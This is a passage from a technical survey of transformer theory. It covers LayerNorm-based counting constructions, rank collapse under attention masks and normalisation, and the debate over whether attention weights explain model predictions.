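however many others compete with it. The modified networks generalised perfectly. In an English–Vietnamese translation model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, the same change raised BLEU from 11.4 to 12.4. For tasks that depend on one token, it seems better to prevent the dilution than to enlarge the signal afterwards. Parity depends on every token, so there is no single position on which to concentrate the attention.

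### The layer-norm hash

Some constructions need LayerNorm to remove a scale that differs from token to token. If $c$ of the first $i$ tokens are ones, a causal head that averages evenly can give token $i$ the fraction $c/i$ and the position label $1/i$, but not $c$ itself. Two tokens with the same $c$ therefore get different fractions.

Merrill and Sabharwal get rid of the denominator with the layer-norm hash, which they use in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023):

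$$\phi(x,y)=\operatorname{LN}(x,\,y,\,-x,\,-y).$$

This is the encoding that numbered the blocks of padding, with a second variable in place of the 1. LayerNorm ignores the common factor $1/i$, so $\phi(c/i,1/i)=\phi(c,1)$. Here are three tokens in a text:

| Position | Ones so far | $(x,y)$ | First two coordinates of the hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | (0.75, 0.25) | (1.34, 0.45) |
| 10 | 3 | (0.3, 0.1) | (1.34, 0.45) |
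| 12 | 4 | (0.33, 0.083) | (1.37, 0.34) |

The dot product of two hashes is 4 if the counts are equal and smaller otherwise. For counts of 3 and 4, it is 3.988. A head that attends to the highest score can therefore find an earlier token with a given count. If the hash uses two counts instead of $c$ and 1, the same operation compares their ratios. For example, a prefix with two ones and four zeros has the same hash as a prefix with three ones and six zeros.

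The hash's dot product for counts $c$ and $c+1$ is only about $2/c^4$ below 4, its value for equal counts. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding removes that difference from a count of about 64 onwards. The number of bits needed grows with the logarithm of the count. The hash therefore suits theorems that allow logarithmic precision, but a network of fixed precision can't use it on arbitrarily long texts.

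A positive $\varepsilon$ causes errors even at low counts. The variance of $(3/i,1/i,-3/i,-1/i)$ is $5/i^2$, which falls to about 0.00001 at position 707. If $\varepsilon$ is also 0.00001, the hash at that position has only 71% of its full length, and a query for a count of 3 scores 2.83 with it. The hash of a token at position 10 with a count of 2 keeps almost its full length and scores 3.96, so the head attends to the wrong token. Multiplying the fractions by 100 before LayerNorm would postpone the problem to about position 70,000, but this again requires larger parameters.

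### What counting costs in one attention layer

How much the parameters must grow depends on the task and on where the normalisation sits. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) works this out for counting the spaces in a sequence of at most $L$ letters and spaces, followed by a boundary token. The network is one attention head with identity matrices for queries, keys and values, and it has no MLP, residual connection or position encodings. A read-out vector $w$ turns the boundary token's output into a number, which must be within 0.5 of the true count so that rounding gives the right answer.

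They ask for the smallest bound that every trainable vector can satisfy. The last column gives the bound that their simplest constructions achieve for $L=100$ and $d=16$, which isn't always the smallest possible:

| Normalisation | Growth at fixed $d$ | Factor for a sixteenfold $L$ | Bound at $L=100$, $d=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $L$ | 16 | 141 |
| After attention, no gain | $L^{3/2}$ | 64 | 250 |
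| After attention, learned gain | $L^{3/4}$ | 8 | 19 |
| Before attention, learned gain | $L$ | 16 | 84 |
| Before attention, no gain | finite limit on $L$ | none | no solution for $L>110$ |

Without normalisation, the boundary token outputs an average of its own value vector and those of the other tokens. If there are no letters, the output lies on the segment between the boundary vector and the space vector, and $n$ spaces put it at the fraction

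$$\frac{n}{n+\gamma}$$

of the way along. Here $\gamma$ is the boundary token's attention weight divided by that of one space. The steps get shorter as $n$ grows, but a linear read-out needs them to be nearly equal. A large $\gamma$ keeps all the counts near the start of the segment, where they are. If the read-out multiplies the fraction by $\gamma$, its error is $n^2/(n+\gamma)$. For $n=100$, $\gamma=20{,}000$ gives 99.50, just close enough. The magnification therefore has to grow like $L^2$. It comes from the dot product of $w$ with the space vector, so each of the two vectors can supply a factor of order $L$.

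Normalising after attention moves the points onto a circular arc. If the boundary and space contributions are perpendicular, $n$ spaces correspond to the angle $\arctan(\omega n)$, where $\omega$ is the length of one space's contribution relative to the boundary's. The read-out gives

$$\frac{n}{\sqrt{1+\omega^2n^2}},\qquad\text{with an error of at most }\frac{\omega^2n^3}{2}.$$

For $n=100$ and $\omega=0.001$, the result is again 99.50, but the magnification is $1/\omega=1{,}000$ instead of 20,000. The arc bends more slowly than the steps on the segment shrink. If the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the boundary token, the divisor grows by 10% on the segment but only 0.5% on the arc, where the ratio is squared.

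The magnification on the arc grows like $L^{3/2}$. Without a gain, the normalised vector has a fixed length, so the norm of $w$ must grow like $L^{3/2}$, and the network is worse off than with no normalisation. A learned gain can provide part of the magnification, so the gain and $w$ each need a norm of only order $L^{3/4}$.

Normalising before attention doesn't change the segment, but it keeps the scores between $-\sqrt d$ and $\sqrt d$. The ratio $\gamma$ therefore can't exceed $e^{2\sqrt d}$, and the longest input on which counting works has length of order $e^{\sqrt d}$. No read-out can fix this, because stretching unequal gaps doesn't make them equal. Learned gains remove the limit, as do the learned query and key matrices in ordinary transformers.

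### A score for every count

The growth in norm comes from asking a single number to track the count. Shaffy and colleagues also consider a classifier, which has a separate output vector for each possible count and picks the highest score. It needs neighbouring counts to be distinguishable, not evenly spaced. If $t_n$ is the position of count $n$ on the segment, the classifier can give count $c$ the score

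$$2t_ct_n-t_c^2=t_n^2-(t_n-t_c)^2,$$

which is highest at $c=n$. All vectors can then stay bounded at every length, and the limit for normalisation before attention disappears.

The classifier instead needs more storage and higher precision, because it stores $L+1$ output vectors and its winning margin shrinks like $L^{-3}$ or $L^{-4}$ in the constructions. In classifiers trained with normalisation after attention, the smallest margin fell from about 0.001 at $L=100$ to 0.000001 at $L=1{,}000$. The networks that output a number also needed fine resolution, and one packed 1,001 counts into an arc of 0.0002 radians. All of these runs used 64-bit arithmetic, so they don't show that either read-out would work at the precision of a deployed model.

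Training confirmed some of the predicted rates. With a cap on every vector, the greatest length that a trained network could count grew in proportion to the cap without normalisation, as predicted. With normalisation after attention but no learned gain, it grew as the cap to the power 0.68, close to the predicted 2/3. With a learned gain, the fitted exponent was 1.00 instead of the predicted 4/3, so the most surprising rate has been proved but not confirmed by experiment. The gain still helped a lot. At a cap of 100, the network with a gain counted to 2,000 and the other two only to 100. At a cap of 1,000, it reached 10,000, although the construction guarantees 20,000, so training did not find a solution that exists.

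We don't know how much of this carries over to a full transformer. An MLP could straighten the segment or the arc, and a second layer could count in another way, so the exponents may change. But if $\varepsilon$ is positive, the parameters must still grow with $n$ in some way. Turning one letter into a space has to change the output by about 1, and Hahn's bound limits that change to $O(1/n)$ when the parameters are fixed. The counting proofs set $\varepsilon=0$. In the construction with normalisation after attention, letters shorten the boundary token's vector before LayerNorm restores its length, so a positive $\varepsilon$ would make the answer depend on the number of letters unless the embeddings compensated.

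Shaffy and colleagues also found that in Qwen3-4B, a language model with 36 layers, the final vectors for neighbouring counts were less than half as far apart between 91 and 100 as between 1 and 10. They caution that this doesn't test their mechanism. In those prompts the total number of items was fixed, and their own model without normalisation can space the counts evenly in that case.

### What is left to disagree about

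The theorems do not conflict once the longest input, the precision and $\varepsilon$ are fixed. Hahn allows that, for any given maximum length, some transformer handles parity confidently, and Chiang and Cholak accept that with a positive $\varepsilon$ the bound applies again to longer inputs. Researchers still disagree about whether LayerNorm makes the right parameters easier or harder to find. The counting results support both answers, since the effect depends on LayerNorm's placement and gain. Shaffy and colleagues also cite Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023), who found that a small encoder without LayerNorm or softmax counted correctly on inputs larger than any it was trained on.

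For parity, one could start from Chiang and Cholak's exact solution, disturb all its weights by increasing amounts, and retrain it in 64-bit arithmetic with $\varepsilon$ at $10^{-5}$, $10^{-10}$ and 0. If training recovered from larger disturbances with smaller $\varepsilon$, the weak signal would be part of the obstacle to training, and LayerNorm's amplification would be helping. If $\varepsilon$ made no difference and the recoverable disturbance shrank as strings got longer, sharpness would be the better explanation. Repeating the successful runs in 16-bit arithmetic would show how much of the gain is lost to rounding.

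The next counting experiment should add learned query and key matrices, a residual connection and an MLP one at a time, keep $\varepsilon$ at its usual value, and measure how the smallest norm that works grows with $L$. Each version should be trained both from the constructed solution and from random weights, because at large caps the runs from random weights did not reach lengths that the theory guarantees.

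## Whether masks and LayerNorm stop tokens from becoming alike

Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average, and repeated averaging makes the vectors more alike. In a deep stack of attention layers, they can all converge to one vector, and later layers then can't tell the tokens apart. This is called rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are all equal has rank 1.

### Collapse in pure attention

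In *Attention Is Not All You Need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved that in a stack of unmasked attention layers without residual connections or MLPs, the token vectors approach a common vector doubly exponentially with depth. This means the number of zeros after the decimal point in their distance from it grows exponentially.

Two tokens with one coordinate each are enough to see why. Call them $x_1$ and $x_2$, let $g=x_1-x_2$ be the gap between them, and use $x_ix_j$ as the score and $x_j$ as the value vector. Token $i$ then gives token 1 the weight $\sigma(x_ig)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the gap after one layer is

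$$g'=g\,\big[\sigma(x_1g)-\sigma(x_2g)\big]\approx\frac{g^3}{4}\quad\text{for small } g .$$

If the tokens start at 0.5 and −0.5, the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.245, then 0.0037, then 0.000000012. As the tokens get closer, their attention weights become more similar, so they average the same tokens in nearly the same way and get nearly equal results.

Dong and colleagues also argued that LayerNorm plays no role in whether tokens become alike. They wrote its rescaling as a matrix that could be merged with the value matrix, which would make a network with LayerNorm equivalent to one without it but with different value matrices. Wu and colleagues found that this step is wrong, because LayerNorm scales each token by its own factor, while a matrix in that position would scale each coordinate by the same factor for all tokens. For example, scaling the tokens $(1,0)$ and $(2,0)$ to length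 1 turns both into $(1,0)$. A value matrix can't do this, because its output for the second token is always twice its output for the first. So this argument fails, though LayerNorm could still play no role for some other reason.

### Measures that disagree

Wu and colleagues measure collapse by

$$\mu(X)=\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i-\bar x\|^2},$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the token vectors. Other researchers use the average cosine similarity between pairs of tokens, or the rank of the matrix $X$. Here is what the three give for 128 tokens of length 1:

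| Arrangement | $\mu$ | Average cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens identical | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pair has cosine 0.99 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 128 |
| Half at one point, half at the opposite point | 11.3 | −0.01 | 1 |
| All tokens mutually orthogonal | 11.3 | 0 | 128 |

The second arrangement is close to collapse but has full rank. The third contains only two distinct vectors, yet its $\mu$ and average cosine are close to those of orthogonal tokens. Halving every vector also halves $\mu$, even though the angles between the vectors stay the same. Several of the disagreements about LayerNorm arise because people have different measures in mind.

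### What a mask changes

The proof by Dong and colleagues requires every token to attend to every other. Wu and colleagues extend the result to any mask with a centre node, a token whose information can reach all the others, which includes causal masks and sliding windows. They assume that each token can attend to itself and that the query and key matrices, and all products of successive value matrices, stay bounded. There is then some $\varepsilon>0$ below which no permitted attention weight falls (this $\varepsilon$ has nothing to do with the constant in LayerNorm). Without LayerNorm, after $t$ layers,

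$$\mu\big(X^{(t)}\big)\le C\,(1-\varepsilon^r)^{t/r}.$$

The radius $r$ is the number of layers that the best-placed centre node needs to reach every token.

A short version of the proof tracks one coordinate of the token vectors and omits the value matrices, whose product is bounded and can be applied at the end. After $r$ layers, at least a share $\varepsilon^r$ of every token's value comes from the centre node. All tokens share this part, so the gap between the largest and smallest values shrinks to at most $1-\varepsilon^r$ times its original size. The same bound applies to each further block of $r$ layers.

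Full attention and the causal mask both have radius 1. For 128 tokens, the radius is 64 if each token attends to itself and one neighbour on either side, and 127 if it attends only to itself and its predecessor. A larger radius weakens the upper bound, so Wu and colleagues infer that local attention slows collapse. The bound alone can't establish this, since the true rate of collapse might be the same for every mask.

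But the inference is right in at least one case we can calculate. Suppose each token spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it may attend to, and we trace backwards from token 128, picking one of those tokens at random at each layer. The trace ends at token 1, which attends only to itself. Getting there takes an average of 6.4 layers under the full causal mask and 254 under a causal window of two tokens, where each step has a 50% chance of moving back one position. Token 128 therefore remains different from token 1 for many more layers under the window.

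The causal mask also slows collapse compared with full attention. In the two-token example, token 1 would stay where it is, and once the two were close, token 2 would move about halfway towards it in each layer. Each layer would therefore about halve the gap, whereas full attention would shrink it to a quarter of its cube.

The bound is a very weak prediction for real networks. If scores range from −5 to 5 and there are 128 tokens, a weight can be as small as 0.0000004. With $r=1$, a hundred layers then lower the bound by about 0.004%. The theorem therefore describes where the tokens go in the limit but gives almost no information about a network of ordinary depth. It also describes a trade-off with the universality results for sparse masks, since a mask that spreads information in fewer layers also tends to make the tokens alike sooner.

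### LayerNorm with rotations

Adding LayerNorm doesn't always stop tokens from becoming alike. In these theorems, LayerNorm only scales each vector to length 1. Wu and colleagues prove that the tokens still converge exponentially to one point if every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects all the vectors together. The theorem assumes that the mask lets every token reach every other and that the initial vectors are linearly independent, so there can't be more tokens than coordinates in each vector.

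LayerNorm can't stop tokens from becoming alike here because scaling vectors to length 1 doesn't change the angles between them. Multiplying them by an orthogonal matrix doesn't either, so only the averaging changes the angles, and it pulls the tokens together.

A causal mask doesn't meet the theorem's condition, because later tokens can't reach earlier ones. A corollary covers this case, but it requires instead that no two token vectors start more than 90° apart. This assumption is plausible. Wu and colleagues checked three texts in randomly initialised BERT and ALBERT models (ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT that reuses the same weights in every layer) and found no negative cosine similarities among the initial vectors.

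### A value matrix that keeps tokens apart

With other value matrices, LayerNorm can prevent collapse. The counterexample that Wu and colleagues give has two tokens with two coordinates, a causal mask, and query and key matrices of 0, so attention is even. In every layer,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}1&w\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The value matrix adds $w$ times the first coordinate to the second. Take $w=2$ and put the first token at $(0,1)$, where it stays. A second token at $(a,b)$ becomes

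$$\Big(\frac a2,\;\frac{1+b}2+a\Big)$$

before LayerNorm. Starting from $(-0.8,-0.6)$, it moves as follows:

| Layer | Second token with LayerNorm | Second token without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, −0.6) |
| 1 | (−0.555, −0.832) | (−0.4, −0.6) |
| 2 | (−0.508, −0.862) | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| 3 | (−0.501, −0.865) | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| 10 | (−0.5, −0.866) | (−0.001, 0.983) |

With LayerNorm, the second token settles 150° away from the first, whereas without it, the gap between the tokens shrinks to 0.017 by layer 10 and continues towards 0.

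Once the second token has settled, each layer first averages it with $(0,1)$. This gives $(-0.25,0.067)$, so the first token has pulled it upwards. The value matrix then adds $2\times(-0.25)$ to the second coordinate, which gives $(-0.25,-0.433)$. This is the old vector at half its length, and LayerNorm doubles it. Without the doubling, the second token would enter the next average at half the length of the first, and the value matrix could no longer cancel the pull.

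The second token ends up at $(-0.5,-0.866)$ from any starting point on a certain 150° arc of the circle, and at the same point as the first token from almost any starting point on the other 210°.

Wu and colleagues generalise this to any number of tokens and dimensions. With a causal mask and a suitable value matrix, the same network has resting states of every rank from 1 to the maximum, with at least $2^k$ of them for each rank $k$. They also prove that a set of inputs with positive measure never converges to rank 1, though their analysis of each token assumes that the earlier ones have already settled. This refutes the claim that LayerNorm plays no role, but in simulations the regions of inputs that led to high-rank states were fairly small.

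The high-rank states can also be less varied than their rank suggests. To have states of every rank at once, the construction uses $w\ge N$ for $N$ tokens. When $w=128$, the second token in the full-rank state lies within half a degree of the point opposite the first. The tokens are linearly independent, but nearly all of them lie on one line.

The construction depends on the causal mask, which lets the first token influence the second but not the reverse. Wu and colleagues suspect, based on preliminary simulations, that no similar states exist when attention is bidirectional.

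### Whether preserving rank settles the matter

*Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (Cirrincione, 2026) comes to the opposite conclusion, claiming that LayerNorm preserves rank exactly under mild conditions and therefore "neither contributes to nor mitigates rank collapse".

The scaling half of the theorem is correct, since multiplying each token by its own nonzero factor can't change the rank of the matrix. But subtracting the mean can lower the rank by one if $(1,\dots,1)$ is a linear combination of the token vectors. The theorem excludes this case, an exclusion described as mild, but the case always arises when the tokens span all $d$ dimensions, as they usually can when the text has more than $d$ tokens.

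The other half concerns affine rank, which is the dimension of the smallest flat space through all the tokens (1 for points on a line, 2 for points in a plane). It fails for these three tokens, which meet all of the theorem's conditions:

$$(1,-1,0,0),\quad(1,-1,1,-1),\quad(1,-1,2,-2).$$

Suppose three token vectors lie on a line, so their affine rank is 1. If LayerNorm moves them to three different points on a sphere, their affine rank rises to 2, because a line meets a sphere in at most two points.

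Even if the claim about exact rank is correct, it doesn't follow that LayerNorm can't mitigate collapse, because exact rank doesn't measure collapse. When each token can attend to itself, a causal attention matrix is triangular with positive numbers on its diagonal, which makes it invertible. If the value matrices are invertible too, the rank never falls at any finite depth, with or without LayerNorm, so by this measure causal attention would never collapse.

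In the counterexample, the determinant of the matrix formed by the two token vectors starts at 0.8 and, without LayerNorm, halves in every layer. After ten layers it is 0.0008, so the rank is still 2 although the tokens are almost alike. A sequence of rank-2 matrices can converge to a matrix of rank 1. LayerNorm doesn't change the rank at any layer, but it changes the vectors that the next layer averages, which changes the limit in this example.

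Cirrincione notes that the theorem concerns rank at each step and doesn't establish how fast tokens converge. That limited claim is defensible and doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues, but the broader claim that LayerNorm never mitigates collapse is wrong.

### Clusters and the placement of the normalisation

Another group of theorists includes the residual connection and treats depth as time. Each layer adds a small step to a token's vector, and the tokens are modeled as particles moving on a sphere. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2026) reviews the results for unmasked attention with post-norm, where the query, key and value matrices are all the identity. In three or more dimensions, the tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. If there are no more tokens than dimensions and they start at random positions, they converge exponentially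 fast.

So in this model, a residual connection and LayerNorm together still don't prevent collapse. But the identity matrix is orthogonal, and LayerNorm didn't prevent collapse with orthogonal matrices in the discrete model either.

The position of the normalisation affects how fast tokens become alike. In *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025) track only the direction of each token and show that the arrangements differ only in a factor that divides the token's speed. This factor is 1 for post-norm and the length of the running sum for pre-norm. The running sum grows from layer to layer, so a step of the same size turns the vector less and less.

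Let $e$ be 1 minus the cosine similarity of two tokens. If all tokens start out orthogonal, then at large depth

$$\dot e\approx-2e\ \text{ (post-norm)},\qquad \dot e\approx-\frac{2e}{t}\ \text{ (pre-norm)}.$$

At these rates, $e$ would shrink by a factor of about 500 million under post-norm and 4 under pre-norm between $t=10$ and $t=20$.

Part of this difference comes from the simplified matrices, which make the length of the running sum grow in proportion to $t$. In randomly initialised networks, researchers have measured growth closer to $\sqrt t$, and putting $\sqrt t$ into the same equation gives a factor of about 190. In simulations by Karagodin and colleagues with random weights, 512 dimensions and one head, post-norm also brought tokens together faster in the end than pre-norm.

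The drawback of slow collapse is that the layers have little effect, since they barely change the tokens' directions. Karagodin and colleagues connect this to the finding that developers can prune deep layers from large pre-norm models with little loss in performance. They favour peri-norm, which also normalises the attention output before adding it to the token's running sum. Gemma 3 reportedly uses this scheme. The first attention outputs are short because random vectors largely cancel when averaged, so normalising them lets early layers move the tokens much further. In later layers, the running sum grows and slows the collapse, as in pre-norm.

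### Clusters under a causal mask

*Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet, 2024) proves that with a causal mask and an identity value matrix, tokens converge to the first token's initial position from almost every starting arrangement, whatever the query and key matrices are. The first token attends only to itself, so it stays fixed while the others are drawn to it.

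They conjectured that when the value matrix has distinct positive eigenvalues, each token instead ends at one of two opposite points along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. These two clusters are the third arrangement in the table of measures, with rank 1 but a large $\mu$. Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition, but a later layer could distinguish at most two kinds of token.

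Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) prove part of the conjecture in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*. Their value matrix may change with depth but must be symmetric with fixed eigenvectors, and the product of the query and key matrices must have a particular block structure. They acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to satisfy these conditions exactly. In the abstract they claim convergence to two clusters, but the theorem in the main text is weaker. They prove that if all earlier tokens have converged, the last one, except on a single path, keeps returning arbitrarily close to one of the two cluster points.

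They also show that the largest eigenvalue has to be positive. If it is negative, a whole region of starting points can lead to a different outcome. In a simulation with 64 tokens in two dimensions and random parameters, 5,000 identical layers of attention and RMSNorm produced two opposite clusters.

No language model has 5,000 layers, so how tokens behave before the limit may matter more than the limit itself. Karagodin and colleagues simulated 200 tokens on a circle in their 2024 paper. By time 150 the tokens had formed seven clusters, which then hardly moved until at least time 500, although the theorem guarantees that they eventually merge. The time to the final state grows exponentially with the square root of the factor that multiplies the scores. With sharply focused attention, a network could therefore reach its last layer while its tokens are still in several groups. These groups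 might be useful, since tokens with related meanings could share one.

### Measurements on BERT

Wu and colleagues tested their theorems on 3,000 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia. They started with BERT's attention layers alone, then tested them with residual connections, with LayerNorm, with both, and finally with the MLPs added. They ran each version with four masks: full attention, the causal mask, a window of one neighbour on either side, and a window of one preceding token.

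With attention alone, $\mu$ fell exponentially under every mask, but more slowly under more local ones. When LayerNorm was added to randomly initialised layers, $\mu$ levelled off well above zero and showed no downward trend even in a 128-layer model. In trained models, LayerNorm helped only in combination with other components. Residual connections without LayerNorm made $\mu$ unstable in deeper layers, while the complete transformer kept it fairly steady.

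Dividing the attention scores by a smaller number made attention more focused and also slowed the decline, as the theorem suggests. The effect was largest under full attention and in the early layers.

The results for the masks fit the theory well. The result for LayerNorm is harder to interpret because $\mu$ depends on vector length. BERT's usual initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, so a single 768-by-768 value matrix shortens a typical vector to about 55% of its length. Without LayerNorm or a residual connection, $\mu$ would fall exponentially even if every angle stayed the same. LayerNorm prevents this shrinkage by definition, so some of the difference it makes to $\mu$ may have nothing to do with tokens becoming alike. Cosine similarities for the same stacks would separate the two effects. The general counterexample also covers only the causal mask, so it can't explain why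 $\mu$ didn't collapse under full attention.

### Collapse at initialisation and in post-norm training

If the tokens collapse before training starts, the model may fail to train. When all the tokens entering a layer are identical, each attention output is the same whatever the attention weights are, so changing the query or key matrix has no effect and the gradients for both are 0. Noci and colleagues (2022) showed that collapse at initialisation makes gradients vanish in this way, and proposed dividing what each layer adds by the square root of the depth. Nait Saada and colleagues (2024) identified a related collapse within a single attention layer as the text gets longer.

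Collapse can also begin during training. In *KiteNorm*, Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer post-norm language model with a high learning rate of 0.01. Early in training, the variance of the vectors entering LayerNorm increased sharply, the average cosine similarity between tokens rose towards 1, and the run diverged.

High variance is a problem for post-norm in its own right. If $z$ is the vector entering LayerNorm, then LayerNorm multiplies the size of a gradient that passes back through it by at most

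$$\frac{\max_i|\gamma_i|}{\sigma(z)} .$$

If the gains are 1 and the inputs have a standard deviation of 2, each LayerNorm at least halves the gradient. A 12-layer model has 24 LayerNorms, so they divide the gradient by about 17 million or more unless the attention steps and MLPs enlarge it. In pre-norm, the residual connection bypasses LayerNorm, so gradients have a path that avoids this shrinking.

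Trochelmann and colleagues then multiplied the output of every attention step and MLP by a small constant before adding it to the input. With a constant as low as 1/24, the tokens moved apart again before the model could diverge, and the variance came back down.

A simple case suggests how this works. Suppose attention is uniform and unmasked, and the value vectors are the tokens themselves. Each attention step then adds $c$ times the average token to every token. This multiplies the average by $1+c$ but leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, so they shrink by a factor of $1+c$ relative to the average. After 12 steps, the relative differences are 0.02% of their original size if $c=1$, and 61% if $c=1/24$.

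The full KiteNorm method also penalises variance above 1 and normalises the input to each step. In one comparison with tuned learning rates, it reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 19.1, compared with 24.8 for plain post-norm, 20.2 for GPT-2's version of pre-norm and 19.8 for the best pre-norm variant. Because the method changes several things at once, we can't tell from these scores how much of the gain comes from preventing collapse. The experiment also didn't establish whether the growth in variance causes the collapse or the reverse, since the scaling affected both.

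### With residual connections and MLPs

Dong and colleagues already saw residual connections and MLPs as the remedy for collapse. Cirrincione goes further and argues that residual connections alone generally prevent it. The supporting theorem is that, for almost every input whose rank is below the maximum, adding the attention output raises the rank. But inputs below the maximum rank have measure zero among all inputs, so the exceptions allowed by "almost every" could include all of them. They certainly include the most important case, in which all tokens are identical, because the attention outputs are then identical too, and adding them leaves the tokens identical.

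The argument also relies on exact rank. In the clustering models, the tokens still approach each other even with the residual connection. The connection weakens each layer's pull on the tokens by an amount that depends on how large the layer's output is compared with its input.

Unlike averaging, an MLP can enlarge the differences between tokens. If its slope is steep enough, it can double a small difference that attention has just halved, but it can't separate tokens that are exactly alike. None of the clustering theorems described here includes MLPs, which Wu and colleagues regard as necessary for moving tokens freely around the space.

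In trained transformers, the tokens become more alike without collapsing. Wu and colleagues followed the token vectors through the layers of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT. The matrices of token vectors kept full rank, and their smallest singular values stayed well above zero. But the absolute cosine similarities between tokens rose with depth, so the vectors crowded around one line. Rigollet reproduces a similar measurement for ALBERT XLarge, in which many pairs of tokens have inner products near 1 by layer 48, the deepest shown.

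LayerNorm doesn't seem essential for keeping tokens from becoming alike. Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm's division from GPT-2 models, and the modified models predict text nearly as well as the originals, which they could hardly do if their tokens had merged. Those models still had their residual connections and MLPs, though, which may have kept the tokens distinct instead.

These modified models could also be used to test this directly, with little extra work. One could compare their cosine similarities and singular values, layer by layer, with those of the fine-tuned copies that kept LayerNorm. If the two sets matched, the residual connections and MLPs would be enough to keep tokens apart in a trained network of that depth. One could then switch off the MLPs in both versions. If tokens became alike only in the models without LayerNorm, then LayerNorm would be able to keep tokens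 apart when the MLPs are off, but would not normally be needed for this.

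## The cases for and against reading attention weights as explanations

When the vectors an attention head averages are nearly alike, its output hardly depends on the weights. A word could then stand out on a heat map, which shades each word by its weight, while making little difference to the output. Since 2019 researchers have argued over how far to trust such heat maps. They disagree partly about the experiments and partly about what counts as an explanation.

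### Faithful, plausible, sufficient

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would signal correct answers, but the highlights would not reflect how the model works. If a judge relies on a model that predicts reoffending, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

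Tests of faithfulness also rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg find that some papers assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they make the same predictions. The assumption is doubtful, because two programs can sort every list identically using different procedures. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that any explanation simplifies the model, so it is always possible to find a counterexample. They prefer to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

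People also disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. If a film review contains two damning sentences, either of which would be enough for a negative verdict, pointing to one of them is a sufficient explanation but not the only one.

### Three positions

Before 2019, it was common to treat attention weights as explanations. Li and colleagues wrote in 2016 that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, defend a more careful version, in which the weights give partial insight into a model and offer "an explanation; not the explanation". People still use attention in this way. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats the sentences with the highest weights as useful for explaining which statutes a model predicts for a legal case,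 and tests this by removing those sentences and seeing whether the predictions change.

Opponents argue that attention weights don't reliably show what caused an output. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) warns against using them to highlight the words "responsible for" a prediction. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) points out that attention maps can show linguistically sensible patterns even when the model isn't computing the relations those patterns suggest.

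A third group accepts much of this criticism but thinks attention weights can explain a model if researchers change how they train it or how they interpret the weights.

### Weights that disagree with other measures

Most of the 2019 experiments used recurrent networks. A bidirectional LSTM reads the text in both directions and gives each word a vector $h_t$, which can carry information from the whole text. One attention layer averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction:

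$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{u\cdot\tanh(Wh_t+b)}}{\sum_s e^{u\cdot\tanh(Wh_s+b)}},\qquad \hat y=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t\alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

Here $u$, $W$, $b$ and $\theta$ are learned, and $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. Each word gets a single weight. The model has no causal mask, no LayerNorm and no second attention layer.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One measure is the gradient of the output with respect to the word, with the attention weights held fixed. Another, leave-one-out, is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared how attention and each measure ranked the words using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A value of 0.37 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 69% of word pairs.

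| Task | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging encoder, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film-review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Sentiment of full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Newsgroup posts, baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
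| Relation between two sentences (SNLI) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Each range covers the averages for the different predicted classes. The averaging encoder processes each word separately, so its vectors contain nothing from neighbouring words, and its weights agree much better with the gradients than the LSTM's do. Jain and Wallace suspect that this is because the LSTM mixes information between words. A weight on $h_t$ applies to everything that has flowed into $h_t$, but the heat map assigns it to word $t$ alone.

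Jain and Wallace admit that many unimportant words, ranked in arbitrary order, could lower $\tau$. But gradients and leave-one-out agree better with each other than either does with attention on every dataset except SNLI, which noise alone would not explain. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing. However, neither gradients nor leave-one-out is known to be right, so their disagreement with attention is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that attention is wrong.

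### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace also kept the vectors $h_t$ fixed and changed the weights. They shuffled the weights 100 times per text and recorded the median change in the output. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

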